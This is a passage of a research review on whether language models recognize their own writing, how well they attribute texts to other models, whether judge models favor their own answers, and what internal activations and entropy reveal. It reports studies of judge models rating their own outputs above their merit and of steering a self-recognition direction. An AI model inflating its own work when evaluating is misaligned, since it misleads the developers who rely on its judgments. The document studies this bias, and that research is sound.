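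These results support only limited conclusions because the programs were short, four of the five models were small, fast or fairly old, and the programs that GPT-5 saw after the cleanup may not have looked like any model's normal work. Even so, researchers need to compare paired results with those of simple rules before attributing them to self-recognition. They also need to check their prompts. In an early version of another task, Barkhordar and Thapa had listed the authors' names in the same order as the programs, and most models scored between 86% and 99% by matching the order.

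According to Barkhordar and Thapa, St. Amand and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion across several kinds of text. They attributed the conflicting earlier results to differences in the type of text and how it was presented, and identified models' tendency to claim the better answer as their own as the main confound.

### Naming the author in late 2026

Newer models have become very good at a related task, telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, on the prose of 860 documents. Accuracy was 55% for GPT-4o (2024), 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Many of the remaining errors were on human drafts that a machine had rewritten or polished. Fable 5.2 was right on 100% of the entirely human texts and 96.5% of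 the entirely machine-written ones.

A larger comparison gave similar results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 texts by people. It did about as well as Pangram 4.1, a detector trained for this task. Because the strongest models can tell machine writing from human writing this well, human comparison texts are now nearly useless for testing whether those models recognize their own writing.

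Desai and colleagues next asked five models to name the model that wrote each text, without giving them a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 laboratories, with about 75 texts from each model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model naming the author | Laboratory, all texts | Laboratory, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Laboratory, texts from the other eight | Exact model |
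|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8 | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6 | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1 | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The top three models clearly recognize the styles of the three big laboratories, and their explanations cite fairly consistent traits. They describe GPT as hedging its claims and favoring aphorisms, Claude as treating opposing views charitably and ending quietly, and Gemini as piling up adjectives and stock phrases. They also mention punctuation, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks.

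A model can correctly identify most texts from these laboratories and still often be wrong when it names one of them. Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% when it named OpenAI, because it also attributed many texts from smaller laboratories to them. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named one of these two for nearly every text. A year after Bai and colleagues saw this bias in 2025, some models still have it.

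Naming the exact model that wrote a text remains very hard. Opus 5.5 named the correct model for about half of the texts from the three models released before mid-2025 and for none of the texts from the 24 released in 2026. Fable 5.2 named the right 2026 model once in 1,792 texts. The models usually named an older model from the same laboratory.

This pattern suggests that models learn one another's styles from their training data. A model's texts spread across the web and enter the training data of later models. By August 2026, machines had apparently written about 31% of the text in a filtered sample of the web. Before its release, a new model can hardly have been trained on much of its own output, but it may have been trained on a great deal of its predecessors' output. Desai and colleagues consider this exposure a plausible explanation for the gap between laboratories, but note that imitation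 among models could also contribute.

The models showed no advantage on their own texts, which they should have had if they had some private access to their own style. Opus 5.5 traced 84% of its own texts to Anthropic, while Fable 5.2 traced 97% of the same texts and Gemini 4 Argon 96%. Argon was slightly worse on Google's texts than on those of the other two big laboratories, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never traced a DeepSeek text to DeepSeek. Only GPT-6.1 Sol did best on its own laboratory's texts, with 83%, but OpenAI was one of the two laboratories it usually named.

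### "This is Claude's style, and I am Claude"

Desai and colleagues asked which model had written a text, but never asked "Did you write this?" A model that can answer the first question could answer the second indirectly. It might reason that a text is in Claude's style, that it is itself Claude, and that it may therefore have written the text. This requires neither a memory of writing the text nor special access to its own probabilities, so an outsider who knew the style and the model's name could reach the same conclusion. The model's answer could still count as self-recognition in the behavioral sense.

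Based on its attribution results, Opus 5.5 would claim 84% of its own texts if it claimed every text it attributed to Anthropic. Its overall accuracy would also depend on the other texts in the test.

| Comparison texts | Own texts claimed | Other texts disclaimed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from OpenAI and Google | 84% | at least 98.8% | over 91% |
| Three other Claude models | 84% | 0.4% | 42% |

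The same rule would score as excellent recognition in one study and worse than guessing in another. The second row is below 50% because Opus 5.5 attributed 224 of the 225 texts by the other Claude models to Anthropic, a higher share than for its own texts. On the full collection, under 13% of its claims would be correct, even if the only other texts it wrongly claimed came from the three non-Anthropic models it most often mistook for Claude.

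Sibling models are thus an obvious problem, but a family's reputation can also lead a judge to attribute a model's work to a different family. Barkhordar and Thapa told GPT-5.3-Codex that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had each written one of two programs, and asked which was Claude's. It was right only 7.8% of the time. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the judge could tell the two styles apart but matched them to the wrong models. Opus 4.6 had put a docstring in only seven of its 257 programs, while its smaller sibling Claude Haiku 4.5 put one in 98% of its programs. The judge may have associated all Claude models, including Opus, with documented code. It may also have attributed the more polished program to the model it rated as stronger. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If Opus 4.6 made the same association between Claude and documented code, it would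 fail to recognize its own plain code.

Asking a model which program each of two authors wrote helps show whether it can tell the programs apart but mixes up the names, or can't tell them apart. GPT-5.3-Codex, given programs by Opus and Gemini, usually picked a different program for each name but got the names backwards. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was shown programs by Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, it picked the same one for both names 90% of the time, usually the longer and better documented one, so it wasn't matching styles to authors.

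Style also becomes a less reliable sign of which model wrote a text when one model imitates another. Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77% of Kimi K2.6's to Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, but none of the texts by their successor, Kimi K3. Fable 5.2 and the other two strong models each attributed at least 89% of K3's texts to Claude, and they noted the same dry wit in K3's and Claude's writing. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distillation (training a model on another model's output). The change in style is consistent with that but doesn't prove it, because models also guess a famous name when they don't recognize an author. Either way, a Claude model using the indirect route would tend to claim K3's texts as its own. If Kimi K3 judged styles as these models did and knew its own name, it would tend to attribute its own texts to Claude and deny writing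 them.

Models can also imitate a style on request. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of Reddit users and asked it to write two comments imitating each one. They then showed it the comments separately and asked which person had written them. For 74 of the 166 users whom Opus 5.5 rated as familiar and had identified from genuine comments, it attributed at least one of the two imitations to the user it had imitated. The question presupposed a human author, but a model that can mistake its own imitation for the work of the person imitated can't rely on style alone to recognize its own writing.

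The remaining weak point is the model's belief about which model it is. In one of the reasoning traces that Bai and colleagues collected, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as a possible author because GPT-5 hadn't been released yet, which was presumably true when its training data ended. A developer can teach a model its name in later training or supply it in a system message, but knowing the name doesn't tell the model how it writes. The result also depends on how exact the match must be. Opus 5.5 would claim 84% of its own texts if the test were only whether they came from its own laboratory, but none if the test were whether the author was exactly Opus 5.5.

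## Do models favor their own text because they recognize it?

Developers often ask a language model to judge which of two texts is better, and sometimes the model wrote one of them. Self-preference means rating one's own text higher than its quality warrants. Suppose a model picks its own answer in 80 of 100 comparisons. If careful human readers also pick the model's answer in 80, the totals show no sign of bias. If they pick it in only 60, the model has favored itself in about 20 comparisons too many.

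Neither total shows why the judge made its choices. It may have recognized the text as its own, or it may favor certain qualities in any text. A writer who likes short sentences will use them and also prefer text that has them, without needing to know who wrote it.

### The summarization experiment

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models favor their own text because they recognize it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that include human summaries, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 chat model summarized the same articles, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short highlights for CNN/DailyMail.

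Each model next read pairs of summaries, one of them its own. In one prompt it had to pick the summary it had written, and in another the one it preferred. The score was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders, so 0.5 is chance. The averaging mattered because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
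|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, XSUM | 0.672 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Preference, XSUM | 0.705 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
| Recognition, CNN | 0.747 | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| Preference, CNN | 0.912 | 0.431 | 0.505 |

GPT-4's recognition accuracy in the study was 73.5%. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the other two models.

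In the yes-or-no test on single summaries, only GPT-4 did clearly better than chance. It gave "yes" a probability below 0.2 for every source, including itself, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 gave it a probability above 0.7 for every source, including people. For comparison with the paired results, each model's score was its "yes" probability for its own summary divided by the sum of its "yes" probabilities for both summaries. On XSUM, GPT-4 scored 0.71 against people, 0.64 against Llama 2 and 0.53 against GPT-3.5. When the models rated single summaries from one to five, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed some self-preference, while Llama 2 rated all the sources about equally.

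GPT-4 might have preferred its own summaries because they were better. To check, Panickssery and colleagues collected 900 human comparisons between the models' summaries. People chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, a much weaker preference than GPT-4's own. Also, when two models each scored their own summaries against the other's, the two scores added up to more than 1. They would have added up to exactly 1 if the models had shared a standard, so each model was favoring its own summaries in at least some of the same pairs. This is good evidence of a bias, but the models could prefer the way they write without recognizing the text as their own.

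### What the fine-tuning changed

The causal claim needs four things to be true:

1. Models rate their own text higher than its quality warrants.
2. They can tell their own text from other text.
3. Making a model better at telling them apart makes it favor its own text more.
4. A judge draws on this ability when the only question is which text is better.

GPT-4's results support the first two, at least for news summaries. To find out whether better recognition leads to stronger preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries labeled with the correct answer to "which did you write?". They then asked the tuned models about authorship and preference on new articles. These are GPT-3.5's scores on XSUM:

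| Training examples | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 0.618 |
| 10 | 0.674 | 0.657 |
| 500 | 0.896 | 0.898 |

The effect carried over to the other collection, CNN. After training on 500 XSUM examples, GPT-3.5's recognition score on CNN rose from 0.481 to 0.738 and its preference score from 0.431 to 0.750. Across models and training runs, the researchers found a linear relation between the two scores. The evidence from Llama 2 is inconsistent. According to the paper's summary, both models passed 90% accuracy after 500 examples, but in the full results Llama 2's average recognition scores are between 0.45 and 0.79.

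Panickssery and colleagues considered whether the causation might run the other way, with the tuned models recognizing their summaries because the summaries had improved. This is unlikely, because judges did not generally prefer the tuned models' summaries to the originals (the average score was 0.46).

They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models fell on the same line, which the researchers took as support for their claim, but the individual results suggest a different explanation. After GPT-3.5 learned to pick the longer CNN summary, its recognition score on CNN dropped to 0.169 and its preference score to 0.188. If it had merely lost the ability to recognize its summaries, its recognition score would have been about 0.5. Instead, it consistently picked the other author's summary, probably because it was still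 picking the longer one regardless of the question.

Training on recognition could have the same effect. The authorship and preference prompts shared the same article, layout and much of their wording, and both required the answer "1" or "2". A model that had learned to answer with the number of its own summary might keep doing so when asked which summary it preferred. Its preference score would then rise without any change in how it assessed the summaries' quality.

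The researchers partly anticipate this in the first version of the paper. They argue that if a model recognizes itself by its verbosity, then verbosity is part of how recognition works and not a rival explanation. That is a fair reply to the objection that length influences both answers, but it doesn't address the possibility that training taught the model a single habit that determines its answers to both questions. The researchers say that their experiments can't fully validate the causal claim.

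Evidence that judges use recognition when nobody asks about authorship is even weaker. For individual pairs, the researchers measured how closely confidence in recognition tracked confidence in preference, using Kendall's τ, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, it was 0.41 before any training. For the untrained Llama 2, it was 0.73, although the model's recognition score was almost exactly at chance, so the two measures can evidently correlate without any recognition. The researchers restrict their claim to models' general abilities and leave open whether recognizing a particular text makes a model prefer it.

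### A taste for familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) offered a simpler explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggesting that judges favor text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to that model (it has low perplexity), so the judge would appear to favor its own text.

One study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies, and had eight models judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The researchers measured bias as the difference between these two rates. GPT-4's was 0.52, the largest of the eight.

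This measure makes GPT-4 look more biased than it probably was. In the study, people preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons (87.6%), and GPT-4 preferred it in 2,012 (89.9%). If a judge's own replies are usually better and it leans toward the likelier winner when in doubt, most of its mistakes will be in its own favor even if it has no bias toward its own text.

To test the role of familiarity, the researchers grouped the comparisons by the difference in perplexity between the two replies. They did this for only six of the judges because they couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Most of the six favored the more predictable (lower-perplexity) reply, and four did so more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the comparisons that included the judge's own reply from the rest. At equal differences in perplexity, four of the six judges chose their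 own replies about as often as other models' replies, as one would expect if they were responding to predictability rather than authorship.

The evidence doesn't include GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, although Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested later also favored low-perplexity text more than people did. It is also correlational, so judges may be responding to other qualities of predictable text, such as plain wording. If familiarity rather than recognition causes the bias, a judge should favor a memorized passage or a formulaic essay by someone else over a less predictable reply of its own.

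### Wrong answers and uncertain judges

Quality is easiest to control on questions with a correct answer. When a judge model prefers its own wrong answer to another model's correct one, the choice may come from uncertainty about which answer is right, even though it looks like bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this uncertainty accounts for most of the self-preference that earlier studies measured.

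Their matched baseline replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Say the correct answer is 12, the judge answered 15 and a third model answered 18. The judge first compares 15 with 12, then 18 with 12. If it favors 15 because it wrote it, it should vote for 15 more readily than for 18. If it just finds the question hard, it should vote for both about equally often. Four invented questions show the calculation:

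| Question | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Probability of voting for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

This judge gives half of its votes to its own wrong answers, but it gives almost as many to other models' wrong answers, so 90% of the bias that appears without the baseline is unrelated to authorship. A paired t-test then compares the average difference with its standard error. Here t is about 1.4, too low to rule out chance with only four questions.

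Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to four earlier experimental designs, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. For open-ended tasks, they used data from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), where three models outside the test decided by majority vote which response was better. On average, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of measured self-preference, and about half of the effects lost statistical significance. This average counts an effect that turns negative as more than 100% explained, but capping each result at 100% lowers it only to about 85%.

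Some judges kept a sizable bias. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0% of its votes, 19.3 percentage points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 23.3 points. These large models made few mistakes, so the estimates come from only 50 and 58 questions.

On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the effect reversed. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than for other models' inferior summaries, and GPT-3.5 showed a similar reversal. The summaries substituted for GPT-4's came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. They could have been better than GPT-4's, even though both had lost to the same reference summary, so the reversal does not show that the two models disliked their own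 writing. Another limitation is that GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, using a prompt that the researchers had checked against a small set of human judgments.

The baseline supports a narrower conclusion than "uncertainty explains 89.6%", because it removes anything that raises a judge's votes for both its own answer and the substitute. Uncertainty would do this, but so would a preference for a style that both answers share. Both effects should be removed when testing whether judges favor themselves, but research into why judges make mistakes should distinguish between them.

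### The same answer before eight judges

Most of these models are old by now, but a preference for their own text also appears in 2026 models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. The answers had no names attached, and the models were told not to guess who had written them.

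For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias was +2. All the judges ranked the same answer, so writing well did not in itself raise a model's bias score.

The average bias was +1.22 places, and it was positive for all eight models, from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the judges' biases is risky. Claude Opus 5's was only +0.97, but it could hardly have been higher, because the other judges already placed Opus's answers near the top and Opus itself ranked them first almost every time.

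A simple count of wins would have overstated some models' preference for their own answers and understated others'. Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges mostly agreed. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own above only 30.2%, but the other judges ranked them even lower. Scores can also hide self-preference. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a five-point scale but ranked them 2.22 places higher, presumably because it scored other models' answers even more harshly.

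Removing the scoring criteria left the bias about the same, at +1.26. In 200 simulated consultations, which the judges read at four lengths, the average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study measures disagreement among models, not medical accuracy. This matters because the same medical assessments shape both a model's answers and the scores it gives. If a model rates a certain drug as the best first treatment, it will recommend that drug and give high marks to answers that recommend it. The other judges may disagree even if the model is right. The model can therefore favor its own answer without recognizing who wrote it, whether or not the drug is the best choice.

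### Favoring a sibling

Shared beliefs and style should also make a judge favor closely related models. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't show by itself whether judges favor the other model in their family.

The two averages can be combined for a rough estimate, however. Let a be the number of places by which judges raise their own answers, compared with judges from other families, and b the number by which they raise a sibling's. If the family average gives all judges and answers equal weight, then

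(a + b)/2 = 1.27.

In the main measure, one of the seven outside judges is the sibling, whose favorable rank slightly reduces the measured bias, so

a − b/7 = 1.22.

The solution is a ≈ 1.39 and b ≈ 1.16. On these assumptions, judges favored a sibling's answer more than 80% as much as their own. Families could differ widely from these averages, but the averages suggest that most of this bias doesn't depend on exactly which model wrote the answer.

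A judge's preference for answers from sibling models fits a shared taste well, but recognition could also explain it, because the judge might mistake those answers for its own. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 attributed nearly all texts by other Claude models to Anthropic, so a judge that favored any text in its family's style would reward its siblings too. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) rules out judges recognizing their exact outputs by giving them none of their own to judge. It also records how probable each judge finds each response, to separate the effect of familiarity from that of family. It cites earlier work by Pombal and colleagues, who found that judges favored models from their own family even when following a scoring rubric.

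### When a label supplies the author

Panickssery and colleagues varied what the judge was told about authorship without changing the text, by labeling the summaries with model names that were sometimes correct and sometimes swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary was 0.73 with correct names and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it mostly preferred the summary labeled as its own. On CNN the figures were 0.94 and 0.89, so it mostly preferred the summary it had written, even when the names were swapped. GPT-3.5 also reversed its preference on XSUM, while the labels barely changed Llama 2's preference.

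Naming the model that produced a piece of work could bias a judge because of that model's reputation rather than because the judge favors its own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this by labeling work only as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model". To remove writing style, they had ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, then rate the sets from one to seven on qualities such as originality and coherence. The choices still differed enough between models that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

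Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After the researchers accounted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average self-preference was +0.003 points. This is convincing evidence that the average effect was close to zero. An analysis of all ten judges that let the effect vary between them also found no significant average effect, but it found large differences, so some judges may have favored their own selections while others marked them down.

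In pairs of selections that a judge had rated about equally, the "your own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "another language model" label, regardless of who had made the selection. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered scores for work labeled as another model's. A second experiment, with 90 research proposals rewritten in a uniform style, found a smaller effect of about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The judges rated proposals labeled as their own as more novel and exciting, but slightly less feasible.

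These results support one part of the causal claim, that information about authorship can change a judge's rating. They don't show that judges normally get this information from the text. In a blind comparison, a judge would first have to recognize its own work, which the label experiments didn't require.

Ansari and colleagues found the opposite effect when they revealed who had written each medical answer. On the same 200 questions, the average bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places, a reduction of about 8%. They take this as a sign that judges respond mainly to features such as style and reasoning rather than to explicit self-identification. But a small effect is also compatible with recognition, because the correct name would add no information if a judge had already recognized its own answer. Swapping the names would be a better test, since the stated author would then not match the text.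 A judge may also fail to connect a model name with itself, a problem that the label "your own" avoids.

### What a preference reveals about recognition

If self-preference remains after a study controls for quality, the judge is responding to something else that is more common in its own writing, such as a turn of phrase, a claim about medicine or low perplexity. It can favor its own text in this way without representing the text as its own.

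Showing that recognition causes the preference requires a stricter comparison. The judge would have to favor its own text over another author's text that was equally good, equally predictable to the judge and equally close to the kind of text it usually rates highly. That advantage would also have to shrink when the judge could no longer tell which text was its own. Panickssery and colleagues suggest paraphrasing a model's text to hide its origin. This is a sensible start, but it also changes how good and how predictable the text is, so a drop in preference would need the same controls.

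A lack of self-preference doesn't show a lack of recognition either, because a fair judge could identify every text it had written and still grade each one on its merits. Chae and colleagues' blind result therefore shows only that if the models recognized their selections, this had no consistent effect on their scores.

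## What inside a model responds to its own text?

A model's answer about who wrote a text, or its rating of the text, is the last step of a long computation. Researchers study the earlier steps through the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token it reads. Each layer of the model combines a token's current list with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the list, number by number. A property that the model represents often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. Researchers can measure how far an activation points in that direction. They can also steer the model, which means adding the direction to its activations, and see how the output changes.

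### A direction for "I wrote this"

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, used both methods on a small open model with 32 layers. (This is Nina Panickssery, not Arjun Panickssery, who led the summarization experiment.) They tested the chat and base versions on four kinds of text, pairing each text the model wrote with a human one. They showed the model each text separately and asked whether it had written it. They scored the model as correct if it gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human one, so a general reluctance to claim authorship wouldn't lower its score.

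| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| News highlights (CNN) | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSUM) | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers about Wikipedia articles (DOLLY) | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of documents (SAD) | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model beat chance on three of the four sets, while the base model seemed to be guessing on all four. But people wrote all of these comparison texts. In a paired test, after the researchers trimmed the texts to equal length, the chat model could still tell its own text from human text but lost most or all of its ability to distinguish it from other chat models' text.

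Before the trimming, both versions of Llama used length as a clue on the news texts, where their own summaries tended to be longer than the human ones. The chat model treated greater length as a sign of its own writing, while the base model treated it as a sign of someone else's and did worse as a result. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that post-training taught the chat model what its output looks like. This fits the results, but the base model may also have failed because nothing in its training connects the "you" in a question with the network processing it.

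Which evidence helped the chat model depended on the length of the text. When the researchers left out the article and the writing instructions, the model's accuracy on one-sentence summaries fell from 61.0% to 40.6%, so it had presumably been using the relation between summary and article. On continuations of about 400 tokens, leaving out the context lowered accuracy only from 65.8% to 65.6%.

Perplexity would have been a better guide to authorship than whatever the model used. In 99% of the document pairs, the model's own continuation had lower perplexity than the human one, typically about a ninth as high. The share was 80% for CNN, 64% for DOLLY and 54% for XSUM. In the paired test, however, the relative perplexity of the two texts hardly predicted how strongly the model favored its own. The correlations on the four datasets were between −0.04 and 0.06, while a model that favored the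 more predictable text would have produced a clearly negative correlation. Perplexity also didn't predict the model's answers when it judged single texts.

To find what produced the verdicts, the researchers took 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly and calculated the average difference between its activations on its own texts and on the human ones. From the resulting direction, they removed the part that corresponded to answering "A", "yes" or "I". When they added the rest to the model's activations on new texts, at moderate strength in layers 14 to 16, the model claimed to have written every text, including the human ones. When they subtracted it, the model denied writing any of the texts, including its own.

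Steering of this kind overrides recognition without improving it. Removing the direction gives better evidence that the model normally uses it. When the researchers removed it at the point where the model answers, claims of authorship fell from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written the text. Removing it didn't affect unrelated yes-or-no tasks or the base model.

The researchers also used a method they call coloring, in which they added the direction only to the tokens of the text under judgment and not at the answer position. This changed the chat model's verdicts on single texts. It also made the model switch its choice between two texts, where the answers were "1" and "2" and neither meant "I".

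The direction's meaning is less clear. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while those at the opposite end were hostile or technical, so it partly measures how closely a text resembles the prose that developers train chat models to write. The direction also affects what the model says about its identity. The model said it was Optimus Prime when the direction was added and denied being LLaMA when it was subtracted, so "self" may be a better name for the direction than "authorship".

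In both the base model and the chat model, the model's own text activated the direction more than human text did as early as layers 4 to 6, even without a question about authorship. This activation became connected with the verdict only in the chat model, mainly between layers 14 and 16. So the base model seems to represent some of the relevant differences in style without using them to answer. Even in the chat model, the connection is fairly weak under natural conditions. The correlations are about 0.11 to 0.14, which account for only 1 to 2% of the variation, although steering can control the verdict completely.

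### Lower uncertainty on its own replies

In the work that measured Llama's entropy on chat replies and web text, G. and Lindsey also studied models that weren't asked about authorship. Five post-trained models answered 20 open-ended prompts, such as "What causes earthquakes?" and "What is consciousness?". Each model then read all five sets of answers while the researchers recorded its entropy at each token. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. If each model had ranked the five sets randomly and independently, the chance of this would have been 1 in 3,125.

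The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models near 70 billion. This dependence on size qualifies the claim in the paper's summary that on-policy entropy is a third to a quarter of off-policy entropy "across model families and size classes".

The effect also depends on training. It was absent in the base model and appeared with supervised fine-tuning, where developers train a model to predict example answers. Direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones, may extend it beyond the assistant's turns. G. and Lindsey find this surprising because neither method requires training the model on text it is currently producing. The finding also complicates Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation that a chat model learns to recognize its outputs through experience with them. A model may learn to recognize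 its future style by imitating example answers, before it has written anything.

The low entropy was concentrated in the assistant's turns. It was strongest for the default Assistant and weaker when a system message assigned another persona. G. separately reports a related experiment from the same project that shows how much such an instruction matters. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question about looking at the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. It then read each answer twice, once under the original instruction and once as a generic helpful assistant.

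For the first 20 tokens, the generic instruction made the same words two to three times as surprising on average. The gap narrowed over the next several dozen tokens as the model adapted to the style. Any good predictor would show this pattern, since nautical talk is more likely from a pirate and is also evidence that the speaker is one. So the experiment shows that a definition of "own text" has to include the conditions under which the model wrote it, but the result isn't separate evidence of recognition.

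### How one token changes the next prediction

Why would a model be more certain while reading its own words? G. and Lindsey suspected that it keeps track of how surprising its input has been. To test this, they fixed a context and recorded the entropy H of the model's prediction. They added one token with surprise S, then recorded the new entropy H′. By repeating this with tokens ranging from the model's favorite to much less likely ones, they could measure the effect of surprise in an otherwise unchanged context. The results roughly followed a straight line,

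(H′ − H)/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β.

The left side is the relative change in entropy. On the right, (S − H)/H is the relative excess surprise, which is zero when a token's surprise equals the model's expected surprise. The slope a measures how strongly the model's uncertainty responds to excess surprise, and β describes how that uncertainty changes when there is no excess surprise.

They fitted the line for the post-trained Llama in 20 chat contexts, for the same model on 50 web passages without chat formatting, and for its base version on web passages. The slope was similar in all three cases. In chat β was strongly negative, while on web text it was near zero for both models. The following figures use invented values (H = 1 nat, a = 0.4, and β = −0.3 in chat or 0 on web text):

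| Surprise of the added token | New entropy, chat | New entropy, web text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 nat (as expected) | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 nats | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When a program samples at temperature 1, surprise equals entropy on average, so the term with a averages to zero, leaving only β. In chat, the model's predictions become more certain even when every word is about as surprising as predicted, but an unexpected word can reverse this.

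The base model reacts to surprise about as strongly as the post-trained one, so the reaction can't come from post-training. It also makes sense for any reader, because an odd word suggests that the writer is less predictable than they seemed. The downward drift, however, comes with post-training and chat format. G. and Lindsey suggest that the reaction and the drift could reinforce each other. A more confident model assigns low surprise to more of its own tokens, and the low surprise makes it more confident still.

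To test whether the model's internal record of surprise affects its output, the researchers sorted activations into groups by how surprising the latest token was and averaged each group. They then moved the model's activations partway toward one of these averages. Moving them toward the low-surprise average lowered the entropy of the next prediction, and moving them toward the high-surprise average raised it.

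The network's activations also encode its own entropy, but steering with this information had almost no effect. Steering across a range of 0.93 nats changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. Surprise and entropy are closely related, and researchers can read both from the activations, but only surprise clearly influenced the model's uncertainty. In any study of activations, finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it.

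The fitted line is weaker evidence about authorship because the chat and web contexts also differ in format and subject. In addition, the chat measurements come from the point where a reply begins, while the web measurements come from running prose. The negative β may therefore reflect the start of an assistant's reply, whoever writes it. A closer comparison would have used someone else's reply in the same position.

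### A stored intention

G. and Lindsey's second mechanism concerns what the model was going to write. They wrote eight pairs of equal-length prompts, one open and one specific, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" and "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". When they sampled 50 replies to each open prompt, the post-trained model returned to the same few topics much more than the base model did. Its topic seems to be largely determined before it writes the first token.

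They then placed the opening of an answer to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", in the model's turn. This opening agrees with what the model was about to write after the specific prompt, but probably replaces another food after the open prompt. According to the paper's figure, the post-trained model's later entropy was higher after the open prompt in all eight subjects. (One sentence in the text gives the opposite direction, but the section heading and the discussion agree with the figure.) The pattern reversed in the base model, perhaps because the inserted topic narrowed a wide-open choice.

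To study explicit reports, the researchers told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer the prompt, examine its answer and finish with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". Wang and colleagues warn that a model may reject an inserted passage because its usual character would never say such a thing. Haggis suits this test because mentioning it is not out of character for an assistant.

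A stored intention could produce the verdict in the following way:

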